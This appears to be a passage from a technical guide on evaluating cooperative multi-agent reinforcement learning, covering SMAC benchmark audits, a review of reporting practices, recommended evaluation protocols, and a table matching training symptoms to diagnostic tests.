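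In a fast reimplementation of the StarCraft battles, private information mattered in six of nine original maps and two of three SMACv2-style maps, so the redesign made no clear difference on this measure. But the measure is lenient, because a scenario counts if any agent under any training method scores above the average for shuffled data. The audit also covered only PPO agents. Memory didn't significantly help them in Hanabi, but that may be due to the agents' limits rather than the game's.

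Reporting has been another weakness. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues reviewed 75 papers published from 2016 to 2022 in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022). A third of the papers gave no proper measure of uncertainty, and many did not state how often the agents were tested or over how many episodes. The number of training runs varied widely and was usually low. Reported results for QMIX on the same StarCraft map differed even after the reviewers accounted for the game version and training time, which suggests undisclosed differences in settings or testing methods.

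The choice of maps can also determine which algorithm appears better. Across 14 maps, QMIX clearly beat VDN. When the reviewers kept only six of those maps, two from each level of difficulty, the difference disappeared and VDN seemed to learn faster.

Gorsane and colleagues recommend ten training runs, tests of 32 episodes every 10,000 steps, 95% confidence intervals and the same tuning budget for every method. They also recommend a final test of 320 episodes, using the best policy found during training. Testing the best policy is reasonable if that policy will be deployed, but it can hide a later collapse in performance, so researchers should also report the full learning curve and the last policy's score.

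### From symptom to test

The table lists common symptoms and the test most likely to identify the cause of each. Earlier sections cover the remedies, such as regularisation for cycling, optimistic updates for a poor convention and clipping for a collapse.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| Policies keep changing but don't improve | Cycling, as each agent reacts to the others' latest changes | Play the current version against all saved versions, then freeze all agents but one |
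| Return is steady but low | A safe but poor convention, formed while partners were exploring | With exploration off, start from a better run's policies or a scripted plan and see whether the team stays there |
| Return suddenly collapses | One harmful update, or a joint shift to another convention | Restore earlier versions one agent at a time |
| One agent is idle | Poor credit assignment, or no useful work left | Replace it with an agent that does nothing, then retrain it beside frozen teammates |
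| Team fails with new partners | A private convention | Compare the diagonal of a cross-play matrix with the rest, then test with the intended kind of partner |
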